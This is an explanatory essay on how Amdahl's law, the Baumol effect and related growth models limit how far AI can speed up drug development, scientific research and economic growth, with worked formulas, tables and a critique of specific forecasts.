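# Amdahl's law and Baumol effects as limits on AI-accelerated innovation

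## What do Amdahl's law and the Baumol effect say about a process made of stages?

Amdahl's law and the Baumol effect both describe what happens when some parts of a process improve much faster than others. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, states that speeding up one part of a job cannot make the whole job shorter than the time the other parts take. The Baumol effect is an economic result about cost. When productivity rises faster in some kinds of work than in others, the work that improves slowly becomes relatively more expensive and often takes up a growing share of spending. Both results predate modern AI, but they have become part of the argument about it because AI systems can now propose ideas, designs and candidate drugs faster than laboratories and hospitals can test them.

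An invention takes several kinds of work before anyone benefits from it. With a new medicine, chemists first find a molecule that might treat a disease (invention). Researchers test it in animals and then in people (testing). A regulator decides whether the company may sell it (approval), factories make it in quantity (manufacturing), and doctors and patients start to use it (adoption). These five stages form the innovation pipeline. Other fields have versions of the same stages, but in very different proportions. A new airliner needs certification, retrained pilots and airlines willing to replace their fleets, while a mathematical proof needs checking but no manufacturing.

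### Amdahl's law

For a decade, people had predicted that single processors were near their limit and that the future lay in connecting many of them. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, replied that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on "data management housekeeping" (Amdahl, 1967). This work seemed to be sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought engineers might halve the overhead on a specialised machine, but probably could not cut it to a third. The overhead alone would then limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

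The 1967 paper has no equations. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name appears, for instance, in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, whose own complaint was that people with bigger machines give them bigger problems. In the notation used here it reads

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{k}}$$

where $p$ is the share of the original total time that goes on the part someone speeds up, $k$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole becomes. To see why, call the original total 1. The part that nobody improves still takes $1-p$. The improved part now takes $p/k$. The speedup is the old total over the new one. However large $k$ gets, $p/k$ can only shrink towards zero, so $S$ can never exceed

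$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Suppose an invention needs four years of inventing, six of testing, one of approval, one of manufacturing and three of adoption, and that each stage begins when the one before it ends. These numbers are hypothetical. If AI made the first stage instantaneous, the timeline would change as follows.

| Stage | Years now | Share of total | Years with instant invention | Share of total |
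|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 4 | 27% | 0 | 0% |
| Testing | 6 | 40% | 6 | 55% |
| Approval | 1 | 7% | 1 | 9% |
| Manufacturing | 1 | 7% | 1 | 9% |
| Adoption | 3 | 20% | 3 | 27% |
| Total | 15 | 100% | 11 | 100% |

If invention were instantaneous, the process would take eleven years instead of fifteen, a speedup of 1.36. Faster invention can't improve on that, and making it ten times faster already cuts the total to 11.4 years. Any further speedup of invention would save less than five months. Faster testing could save more time. Making testing three times faster would save four years, as much as making invention instantaneous.

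Speeding up the whole process tenfold, rather than just one stage, would cut the total to a year and a half, but adoption alone takes three years. In the formula, $p$ would have to be at least 0.9. Even if only approval still took its full year, the other fourteen years of work would have to fit into six months. Doubling the speed of all five stages, a more modest gain, would cut the total to seven and a half years, which is much shorter than the total with instant invention alone.

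### Latency, throughput and yield

Everything so far has been about latency, the calendar time that one project takes to pass through all the stages. A country or a drug company may care at least as much about throughput, the number of projects that leave the pipeline each year, and may also care about yield, the share of projects entering a stage that pass it. Each of the three can change without the others, and a good deal of confusion about AI and science comes from treating them as the same thing.

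If hospitals start 20 trials a year and each trial lasts six years, 120 trials are under way at any moment. If funders pay for twice as many sites and staff, 240 trials can run at once and 40 can finish each year. Throughput doubles, but each trial still takes six years. This follows from Little's law, a result from the study of queues. In a steady system, the average number of items inside equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one stays. Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, illustrate it with a wine cellar that holds about 160 bottles and whose owner buys eight a month. The owner can work out that a bottle stays there for 20 months on average without tracking individual bottles.

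Computer hardware has long shown this split. In an October 2004 talk, the computer scientist David Patterson reported that bandwidth (how much data a device can move per second) had improved by a factor of 120 to 2,200 over 20 to 25 years across four technologies, while latency (how long a single operation takes) had improved by a factor of only 4 to 20. More money can often buy more capacity, but it may not make a single item go through faster, as with a trial that has to watch patients for five years.

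Now suppose AI lets inventors supply 100 candidates a year, up from 20, which matched what the hospitals could test. The hospitals still test 20 a year, so throughput doesn't change and the other 80 join a queue each year. After five years, 400 are waiting, and a candidate that joins the queue then will wait 20 years for its trial to begin. Even if inventing it took no time, it would reach users after 31 years, compared with 15 before.

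In practice, drug companies drop most of their surplus candidates, so when the first stage speeds up, most candidates never get tested. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares AI drug discovery to seven lanes of traffic feeding one slow toll booth, where a Ferrari moves at the same speed as an old Toyota. The booth represents the Phase 2 trial, which looks for the first evidence that a medicine helps patients.

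There are signs of such a queue in laboratories. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards work such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and they recorded scientists' impressions of their backlogs rather than measuring them. Still, one would expect these answers if ideas had become easier to produce but experiments had not become easier to run.

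How much is lost while hypotheses wait to be tested depends on how good they are. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that it did not look at the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering. Quality also affects the yield from testing. If one tested candidate in ten succeeds, 20 tests a year produce two successes. If a surplus of candidates lets testers pick a better 20, and one in five of those succeeds, they get four successes a year with the same hospitals and the same six-year trials.

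Amdahl's law leaves out this gain from better selection, because it assumes a single project that is certain to succeed. Whether AI does pick better is an empirical question that small demonstrations do little to settle. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a Stanford researcher, Gary Peltz, who chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, while the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the system's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. The result is encouraging, but it covers only five drugs, tested in cells, and was reported by the system's developer.

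The binding stage, the one whose improvement would help the whole process most, can therefore depend on whether the goal is lower latency or higher throughput. Testing is the binding stage for latency in the example because it takes longest. The binding stage for throughput is the one with the least capacity, which might be a quick one. A regulator who takes only a year per application but can handle just ten applications a year would cap the whole pipeline's output at ten a year.

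### The Baumol effect

The economist William Baumol wanted to explain why American cities kept running short of money even under reforming mayors. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) starts by dividing economic activity into two kinds. In the first kind, such as manufacturing, labour is a means to a product, and new machines and methods keep raising output per hour. Someone buying an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it. In the second kind, the labour is more or less the product itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human work to perform, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce that.

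The step that does the work is about wages. People can change jobs, so pay in the two kinds of activity cannot drift apart forever. If productivity in manufacturing rises by 2% a year and wages rise with it, labour costs per air conditioner stay flat. The horn players' wages have to rise by about as much, or in time there will be no horn players, yet they produce no more music per hour than before. The quintet therefore costs 2% more every year. After 35 years it costs twice as much relative to air conditioners, and after 70 years four times. In Baumol's notation, the cost of a unit from the stagnant sector is

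$$C_1 = \frac{W e^{rt}}{a}$$

where $W$ is the starting wage, $r$ the growth rate of productivity in the progressive sector, $t$ the time that has passed and $a$ the constant output per hour of the stagnant sector. It rises without limit. The cost of a unit from the progressive sector stays constant. Nobody in the stagnant sector has to become lazier or more wasteful for this to happen.

If buyers can do without the product, they buy less of it, as in Baumol's examples of fine handmade pottery and large stately houses. If they insist on having it anyway, as families do with higher education, it absorbs an ever larger share of the workforce. Medical testing looks like the second case as long as the law requires it for every new drug, because a company cannot respond to expensive trials by selling less-tested medicines.

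When society keeps the outputs of the two sectors in a fixed proportion, Baumol's model turns out to be Amdahl's law in other clothes. Let $1-p$ be the stagnant sector's share of workers at the start, and let $k = e^{rt}$ be how many times more productive the other sector has become. Baumol's equations then give the stagnant sector's share of all workers as

$$\frac{1-p}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{k}}$$

and this is also the formula for the share of a project's time that goes on the stages nobody has sped up. Total output per worker, compared with the starting point, grows by precisely Amdahl's $S$. Fixed proportions are the natural assumption for a pipeline, since each successful project needs one round of testing, one approval and so on. In the table above, testing goes from 40% of the total to 55% although it lasts six years in both columns. That is the Baumol effect with calendar time in the place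 of workers.

The parallel between Amdahl's law and Baumol's argument does not extend to prices. In Amdahl's law, the slow stage takes up a larger share of the total time as other stages speed up, but it takes no longer than before. In Baumol's argument, the slow stage also becomes more expensive, because the nurses and physicians who run a trial could earn more elsewhere as the rest of the economy advances. AI could therefore raise the cost of a trial relative to everything else without changing its length.

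### Who applies this to AI, and who rejects it

Most writers who apply Amdahl's law to AI use it to argue that a forecast is too optimistic. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project. Doing both a hundred times faster then shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time goes to steps such as winning a grant (12 to 18 months from submission to award), recruiting patients, breeding mice and waiting for ethics boards. Blekhman concludes that funders, universities and journals should speed up their own procedures. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), Duraisamy guesses that AI can address perhaps 30% of the bottleneck in aviation, which limits the speedup to a factor of about 1.4, and adds that even this would transform the industry. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) considers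 a hardware design project in which generating the design takes 20% of the time. A generator 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of 1.235, and the maximum possible is 1.25.

None of these shares is a measurement. Blekhman's 5% is a supposition, Duraisamy qualifies the 30% with "perhaps", and *Between Spark and Silicon* says that its 20% is not an estimate for real projects. It also says that its calculation is an argument against a faulty extrapolation and that broad gains from AI remain possible. The formula's arithmetic is beyond dispute, but people disagree about $p$, and a large enough $p$ supports a very optimistic view.

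*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If 90% of scientific labour is routine work that AI can speed up almost without limit, and 10% consists of insights that have to come one after another, the maximum speedup is tenfold, which matches the forecast. This match is weak evidence, because the 90% is an assumption and a different figure would have matched a different forecast.

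In medicine, the disagreement is about whether AI can speed up testing. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, holds that regulation and "the grind of clinical trials" will constrain medicine more than ever in the age of AI, and that spending billions on faster laboratory research will not change this. Amodei has speculated that trials will shrink to about a year once models design better drugs, a view that Teslo calls common but flawed in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes and then disputes a more sweeping version of the optimists' case, in which superintelligent systems in charge of large numbers of laboratory robots would design better experiments, need fewer measurements and simulate what they could not measure. If the optimists are right, the figure of 1.36 is wrong, because it assumes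 that testing still takes six years.

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because estimates cover different parts of the pipeline. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) projects a potential hundredfold acceleration of scientific discovery, with AI agents and robots running experiments without waiting for people. If the entire invention stage in the example sped up that much, it would take about two weeks instead of four years. The time from first idea to widespread use would still be eleven years. A laboratory could therefore accurately report a hundredfold gain even though the drug reached patients only about a third faster.

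Others expect the answer to vary by field. Google DeepMind says AI agents make conjectures abundant, while refuting them remains a slow physical and institutional process. It treats mathematics and computer science as the major exceptions, because a computer can check the results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly expects disciplines to accelerate at different rates, depending on how well each can remove its validation bottlenecks, partly with AI's help. Economists have also applied the argument to whole economies. According to Balsinde's summary of Chad Jones and Chris Tonetti's model in *Past Automation and Future AI*, explosive growth is delayed by decades because tasks cannot substitute for one another.

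### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation that fifteen years can fall only to eleven assumes that every project needs all five stages and that each takes as long as it did before. But a change in one stage can alter the amount of work in another. A drug with a large effect may need a smaller trial to show that it works, which would shorten testing even if nobody worked faster. A change can also add work. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists in the Google and MIT survey who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

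The calculation also assumes that each stage starts only after the previous one has finished. If a company builds its factory while the regulator is still reading the application, the process in the example takes a year less, even though no stage runs faster. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, sets the shortest possible latency. *Between Spark and Silicon* notes that overlapping two kinds of work can shorten that path even when the total amount of work stays the same.

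The most important assumption is that slow stages stay slow. Amdahl was careful about it, acknowledging in his 1967 paper that engineers had overcome one bottleneck after another, even though it was hard to foresee how they would. Baumol, too, called the difference between the two kinds of activity a matter of degree, noting that jet aircraft had raised the productivity of a professor flying from New York to California to lecture.

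Baumol's later essay *Information Technology and the Service Sector* (1985) shows how such a classification can become outdated. It applied the argument to computing itself. Hardware was getting cheaper so fast that software and other "handicraft" work took up a growing share of the budget, rising from perhaps 20% to about 80% during the 1970s, by the estimates Baumol cites. The diagnosis was right for its time, and it put writing software in the same class as teaching and playing the violin. In July 2026, Google DeepMind wrote that AI coding agents had reshaped the working practices of software engineers in barely a year.

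## How much does research speed up when AI does only some of its tasks?

Amdahl's formula holds fixed the people and money assigned to each part of a job. But a laboratory whose computers become cheaper or more capable can spend less on them and hire more people for the work that computers can't do. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this shift in a model of how AI speeds up research. (He is not the Chad Jones whose model with Chris Tonetti concerns the whole economy.) In his main example, research would go 2.25 times as fast if machines did their present share of it infinitely well. Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks that researchers now do.

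### Jones's model

Jones treats research as a set of tasks that all contribute to some outcome, such as survival with a particular cancer. Machines, which include centrifuges, telescopes and statistical software as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between machines and people to make progress as fast as possible. The gain from better AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and what Jones calls the bottleneck parameter, θ (theta). Theta measures how far doing more of one task can make up for doing too little of another.

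Theta determines which kind of average of the task speeds gives the project's overall speed. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each running at a speed of 1, and a machine raises one of them to 100. The arithmetic mean (theta = 1) rises to 50.5. Exam marks work like this, since good answers to some questions make up for blanks elsewhere. The geometric mean (theta = 0) is the square root of the product, which is 10. The harmonic mean (theta = −1) is two divided by the sum of 1/1 and 1/100, or about 1.98. If the machine's speed increased without limit, the arithmetic and geometric means would too, but the harmonic mean would never exceed 2 because the other task would still run at a speed of 1. Jones (2026) makes this point about bottlenecks in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

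With many tasks, the combined output of research is

$$R = \left[\int_0^1 r(j)^{\theta}\,dj\right]^{1/\theta}$$

where $r(j)$ is the output of task $j$ and the integral runs over all tasks. Jones assumes that theta is negative. Economists usually express the same idea as an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one task replaces another, which here equals $1/(1-\theta)$. At a theta of −1 the elasticity is one half. Any elasticity below one makes the tasks weak links, meaning that all of them are essential and abundance in some cannot make up for scarcity in others.

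Under Amdahl's law, the overall speedup $S$ is the weighted harmonic mean of two speeds, 1 for the unimproved part and $k$ for the improved part. Each part's weight is its share of the original time.

### What infinitely good machines would add

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research and development spending in American and international statistics, so Jones usually sets the machines' share at one third. Now let the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, with theta at −1. If everyone stays on the same work, Amdahl's formula applies with $p = 1/3$, and research goes $1/(1-1/3) = 1.5$ times as fast. (When a laboratory has divided its budget in the best way, the machines' share of spending equals their weight in the average, so one can read $p$ off the accounts.)

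The machine tasks now cost nothing, though, which frees a third of the budget. Researchers used to have two thirds of the money and can now have all of it, 1.5 times as much. Their tasks were the only ones still holding research back, so progress rises by another factor of 1.5, to 2.25. For any negative theta and any machine share $s$, the limit is

$$(1-s)^{1/\theta} \times \frac{1}{1-s}$$

The left-hand factor is the gain without reallocating inputs, and the right-hand factor is the gain from reallocating the budget. When machines account for one third of spending, the limits are as follows.

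| Theta | Kind of average | Inputs left in place | Budget moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or higher | Geometric, arithmetic | No limit | No limit |
| −1/2 | Between geometric and harmonic | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Minus infinity | The slowest task alone | 1 | 1.5 |

Moving the budget may increase throughput without reducing latency. If a laboratory's teams take three years over each project, two on human tasks and one waiting for machines, instant machines would cut each project to two years, improving latency by a factor of 1.5. If the laboratory then spent the freed money on 50% more teams, it would finish 2.25 times as many projects a year as it did originally, but each would still take two years. Extra staff would shorten a single project only if they could share its work, as with labelling thousands of images.

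There is some evidence that laboratories add people where AI leaves work to do. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cavalli of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The study found that after AlphaFold appeared, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to validate and interpret its predictions.

The figure of 2.25 is a high estimate, because the non-labour third of research spending also pays for buildings, chemicals and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, making it infinitely good removes a sixth of the total burden instead of a third, and the speedup falls to $(5/6)^{-2}$, or 1.44. Even that would add up over time. Jones compares productivity growth of 1.8% a year, which transformed living standards after the Industrial Revolution, with growth of 2.6%, which is 1.44 times as fast.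 After 150 years at the higher rate, people would be about 50 times as rich as today.

### When AI takes over human tasks

The work that people still do sets the limit of 2.25, so the way past it is for AI to do some of that work too. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of today's human tasks that stays with people. With theta at −1 and infinitely good machines, the limit becomes

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\rho\right)^{-2}$$

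If AI takes on 25% of human research tasks, $\rho$ is 0.75 and progress can speed up at most 4 times. If AI takes on 90%, the limit is 225 times. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress on some outcome ten times as fast, and setting the formula for this limit equal to 10 gives a $\rho$ of 0.47. AI therefore has to take on about half of human research tasks before a tenfold speedup is possible, however well it does them.

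Machines of finite productivity have to take over more tasks than infinitely productive ones to achieve the same speedup. Jones assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks. A tenfold speedup then requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's if they take over 60% of the human tasks, or about 10 times as productive if they take over 80%. With 90% of human tasks automated and machines 10 times as productive, Jones's formula gives a speedup of about 14, far below the limit of 225.

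Automation without better machines speeds up research even less. If machines took over every human task but were no more productive than today's, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Machines in this example do half of the tasks for a third of the money, so they are cheaper than people, but not by a large factor.

The limits of 4 and 225 also assume that everything in the non-labour third, including microscopes and buildings, improves without limit. Jones warns that the multiples shrink if it does not, and one can use his model to calculate by how much. If AI does 90% of the human tasks infinitely well but only half of the machine tasks, the limit drops from 225 to 18. If AI did every human task instantly and for free but improved none of the equipment, the limit would be 9.

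These results are sensitive to theta. If theta is −1/2 instead of −1, a tenfold gain is possible once AI has taken over about 30% of human tasks, as long as the equipment also improves without limit.

### The evidence on theta

The value of −1 comes mainly from *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, a 2019 paper by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones that studied 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They used each person's solo and joint work to build an index of how many citations that person's work tends to attract. They then compared teams with different mixes of people to estimate which kind of average of the members' indices best predicts the citations to a team's joint work. Theta here describes how the members' abilities combine, and in the median field it was close to −1. A team therefore did about as well as the harmonic mean of its members'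 indices would suggest, so the less-cited members mattered more than the most-cited ones.

Jones writes that theta is below zero in all of the hundreds of fields analysed, while the 2019 paper states only that it is below one. The difference matters because infinitely good machines run into a limit only when theta is below zero.

Jones acknowledges that these estimates come from differences among people rather than machines, but holds that the same principles apply to AI. There are several reasons to doubt that the estimated value carries over. No team had a member who was a million times as productive as the others, so the estimates describe fairly moderate differences. Ahmadpoor and Jones also could not observe tasks, because a list of authors doesn't show who did what. A little-cited co-author might lower a paper's citations by doing an essential task badly, which would be a bottleneck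 in Jones's sense. But well-known scientists might also give their less ambitious projects to junior colleagues, which would lower citations without any bottleneck. Finally, a laboratory with very cheap AI can redesign its work to need less of whatever is scarce. That would raise theta over time, and we could not predict the change from the citation records of human teams.

Jones also appeals to history. Software can run a regression on a million observations in seconds, which would take a lifetime by hand. Yet economics does not seem to have advanced ten times as fast since economists got such software, though Jones concedes that this is hard to measure. He makes the same point about telescopes in cosmology and about AlphaFold, which solved an important problem but left drug designers with many other steps.

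These examples are good evidence that bottlenecks exist but poor evidence about theta, because nobody knows what share of the work the machines took over. Suppose calculation accounted for 10% of spending on economic research. Making it a million times as productive would speed up progress only fourfold, even under the geometric mean, which puts no upper limit on the speedup.

Theta also depends on whether a mistake in one task can ruin the whole project. A rocket without an engine does not fly, however good its other parts are, and an AI system that gets 98% on an exam may still ruin a project in which every step has to be right. If failure at one task means failure overall, theta is zero or lower, which rules out the arithmetic mean but does not distinguish −1 from −1/10. Jones proposes experiments that would vary how well particular tasks are done and measure the effect on the result.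 Without them, −1 is a reasonable guess, and multiples such as 2.25 and 225 are better read as illustrations than as forecasts.

### When the stages multiply

Agrawal and his co-authors arrive at a very different formula. They divide scientific work into four stages: raising a question, finding an idea, generating a design and testing it. Overall productivity is the product of the four:

$$\omega = \alpha \times \beta \times \gamma \times \delta$$

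Their main example is a team looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the team comes up with a question in a given period, and $\beta$ reflects how well it searches through combinations of existing ideas. The parameter $\gamma$ is the probability that a proposed molecule passes its test, and $\delta$ is the number of tests one scientist can perform per unit of time.

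In this form, a tenfold improvement in any stage makes the whole process ten times as productive, even if the other three stages don't improve. Under Amdahl's law with four stages of equal length, the same improvement gives a speedup of 1.29, and even an infinite one gives only 1.33.

Most of the gap arises because the formulas measure different things. Amdahl's law adds up the time each part takes, while Agrawal and colleagues multiply probabilities, as one would to find the chance of passing several stages in a row. Their $\gamma$ is the yield from testing, so their formula includes the gain from better candidates, which Amdahl's law leaves out. If AI designs molecules of the same quality ten times as fast, a laboratory gains much less than if they pass ten times as often, because it still has to run as many tests for each success. The multiplying form therefore suits AI that improves candidates,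 while the harmonic form suits AI that produces them faster. Gains in yield are also limited, because no probability can exceed one. If one molecule in five passes today, perfect design would multiply successes by only five.

The formula from Agrawal and colleagues also assumes that the team has enough scientists to run all the tests it needs, even if it finds a new question and a new idea in every period. Ideas therefore never queue for testing as they do for hospital trials. Agrawal and colleagues expect experiments and clinical trials to hold back output in some fields, perhaps for a long time, but their formula does not limit how many tests can run. Their test is also only whether a molecule binds to a protein, which is much cheaper to find out than whether it helps a patient.

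### Amodei's forecast for biology

Jones opens his paper with a quotation from Dario Amodei and tries, among other things, to quantify Amodei's idea of "marginal returns to intelligence". Amodei set out the idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, starting from how economists think about labour and capital. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots don't help much once it has run out of planes. Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful. He lists five candidates: the speed of the outside world (cells and animals grow at their own pace), missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, constraints from humans such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

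Amodei therefore accepts that bottlenecks exist but, unlike the pessimists, he expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace animal experiments. The "powerful AI" he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It acts as a "virtual biologist" that not only analyses data but also designs experiments and carries them out by controlling laboratory robots or telling people what to do.

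Amodei bases his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century", on the rate of major discoveries. He thinks that perhaps one a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. He notes that the same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

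The CRISPR story suggests that a lack of insight delayed an important discovery. But Amodei's examples are all successes, where the missing insight tends to look obvious in hindsight, and they leave out ideas that researchers had early but could not test. Amodei separately assumes that the rest of medical progress mostly follows from major discoveries, so ten times as many discoveries would make progress about ten times as fast. If major discoveries drove only half of progress and the other half continued at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries would speed up the total by a factor of 5.5.

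In Jones's model, a tenfold speedup on a fixed budget requires AI to do most of the work, or bottlenecks to be weaker than the harmonic mean implies. With theta at −1 and the machine share at one third, AI has to take over at least 53% of human research tasks, and all the equipment has to improve without limit. If only half of the equipment tasks improve, AI has to take over about 78%. If none of them do, a tenfold gain is impossible. A virtual biologist that does nearly everything biologists do would easily pass the thresholds for human tasks, so the forecast depends heavily on whether AI can also speed up the physical work of research.

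The budget could also grow. In Jones's model, doubling spending doubles the rate of progress, so a fivefold gain in efficiency would be enough for a tenfold speedup if society also spent twice as much. But human research would also have sped up over the 50 years. If biologists' budgets had grown by 2% a year, they would have done the equivalent of about 85 years of research at today's pace, and AI working at ten times today's pace would need about eight years to match them.

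Jones's model has no term for the time an experiment takes, and Amodei is more cautious on this point. He is very sceptical that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. Both would require a pace at least a hundred times today's, but a decade has room for many more rounds of experiments that have to follow one another than a single year does, with many projects running in parallel. Amodei thus expects a much larger gain in throughput than in latency, though his forecast for medicine still depends on trials being shortened to about a year.

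## Does the same logic limit growth in the whole economy?

An economy also depends on tasks that cannot substitute for one another. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. They argued that whatever is essential yet hard to improve may hold growth back, however fast everything else gets better. But they also found that growth could become explosive if AI took over all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

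The history of computing fits the argument. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Charles Jones, 2026) points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. Someone still has to decide which hypothesis to test. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

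### Machines that improve faster than people

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much of past US growth came from automation and use the result to simulate future growth. In their model, output depends on a fixed list of tasks, such as tilling soil or keeping accounts, and every task is essential. The March 2026 version sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. This would correspond to a theta of about −2.3 in Benjamin Jones's model of research, so bottlenecks are tighter than under the harmonic mean.

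The value of 0.3 has some support. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits because they include some substitution that comes from automating new tasks. They also point out that the share of US business income going to computers peaked at about 4.3% in the dot-com era and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If tasks could easily replace one another, we would expect that share to have risen.

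A firm uses either a machine or a person for each task, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk does a task for \$10 and a machine does it for \$12, but the machine's cost falls by 4% a year. After four or five years the costs are equal and the firm switches, which at first saves nothing. Ten years after the switch, the machine does the task for about \$6.65, and the firm saves a third. The benefit of automation therefore comes after the switch, as the machine's cost keeps falling.

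Jones and Tonetti apply this to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and more capital cannot account for. In US private business it grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. They split it as follows:

$$g_{TFP} = b + s_K\,(g_M - g_H)$$

Here $g_M$ and $g_H$ are the rates at which machines and people get better at their tasks, and $s_K$ is capital's share of income, which averages 35%. The baseline $b$ combines people's own improvement with everything unrelated to automation. Jones and Tonetti find that $b$ is at most −0.1% a year and that machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, so almost all productivity growth comes from machines. This is more plausible because the official figures already exclude the effect of better education. They doubt that a graduate without a computer today would write essays or invert matrices much better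 than one in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti next suppose that firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared because of the Baumol effect. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%, and fast improvement in such a small part of the economy adds little to overall growth. The exercise assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with fewer uses for them, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge may not be true.

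A weaker point is where the automation rate comes from. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector and to estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. For private business, the automated share rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. This number goes straight into the limit on the baseline:

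$$b \le 2.3 - \frac{1.7}{1-0.3} \approx -0.1$$

The 2.3 is the annual growth of labour productivity, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income. The fraction is the part of that growth that comes from automation concentrating workers on fewer tasks. The inequality holds if firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the limit on $b$ would rise to 1.1%, nearly all of productivity growth, and the machines' minimum lead over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case, but their method could then guarantee a loss of only a few per cent, rather than 87%.

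They plan to repeat the queries many times to obtain error margins, which would reveal random errors but not a mistake that ChatGPT makes every time. The headline estimate has also changed. In a February 2026 talk on an earlier version, summarised by Balsinde, they attributed around half of past growth to automation. We can be fairly confident that growth depended on giving machines new tasks, but the 87% estimate is fragile.

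### What infinitely good software would be worth

The model also gives a simple formula for what happens if AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. Let $Y_1$ be the output of those tasks, $Y_0$ the output of all others, $\sigma$ the elasticity of substitution, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ weights for the importance of each group. Total output $Y$ satisfies

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = a_0\,Y_0^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + a_1\,Y_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

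With $\sigma$ below one, the exponent is negative, so the last term shrinks to zero as $Y_1$ grows without limit. In a competitive economy, each term's share of the sum equals that group's share of GDP. If the automated tasks account for a share $s$, removing their term leaves $1-s$ of the original sum. Raising both sides to the power $\sigma/(\sigma-1)$ then gives

$$\frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y_{\text{old}}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

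This is the same limit as Benjamin Jones's for a laboratory that does not move its budget. The gains in GDP are as follows.

| Elasticity | Software (2% of GDP) | One third of GDP | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 1% richer if the elasticity of substitution is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI doing everything a remote worker with a computer could do, which they take to be half of all human work and a third of GDP. They report a gain of 18%, but their formula gives 19%.

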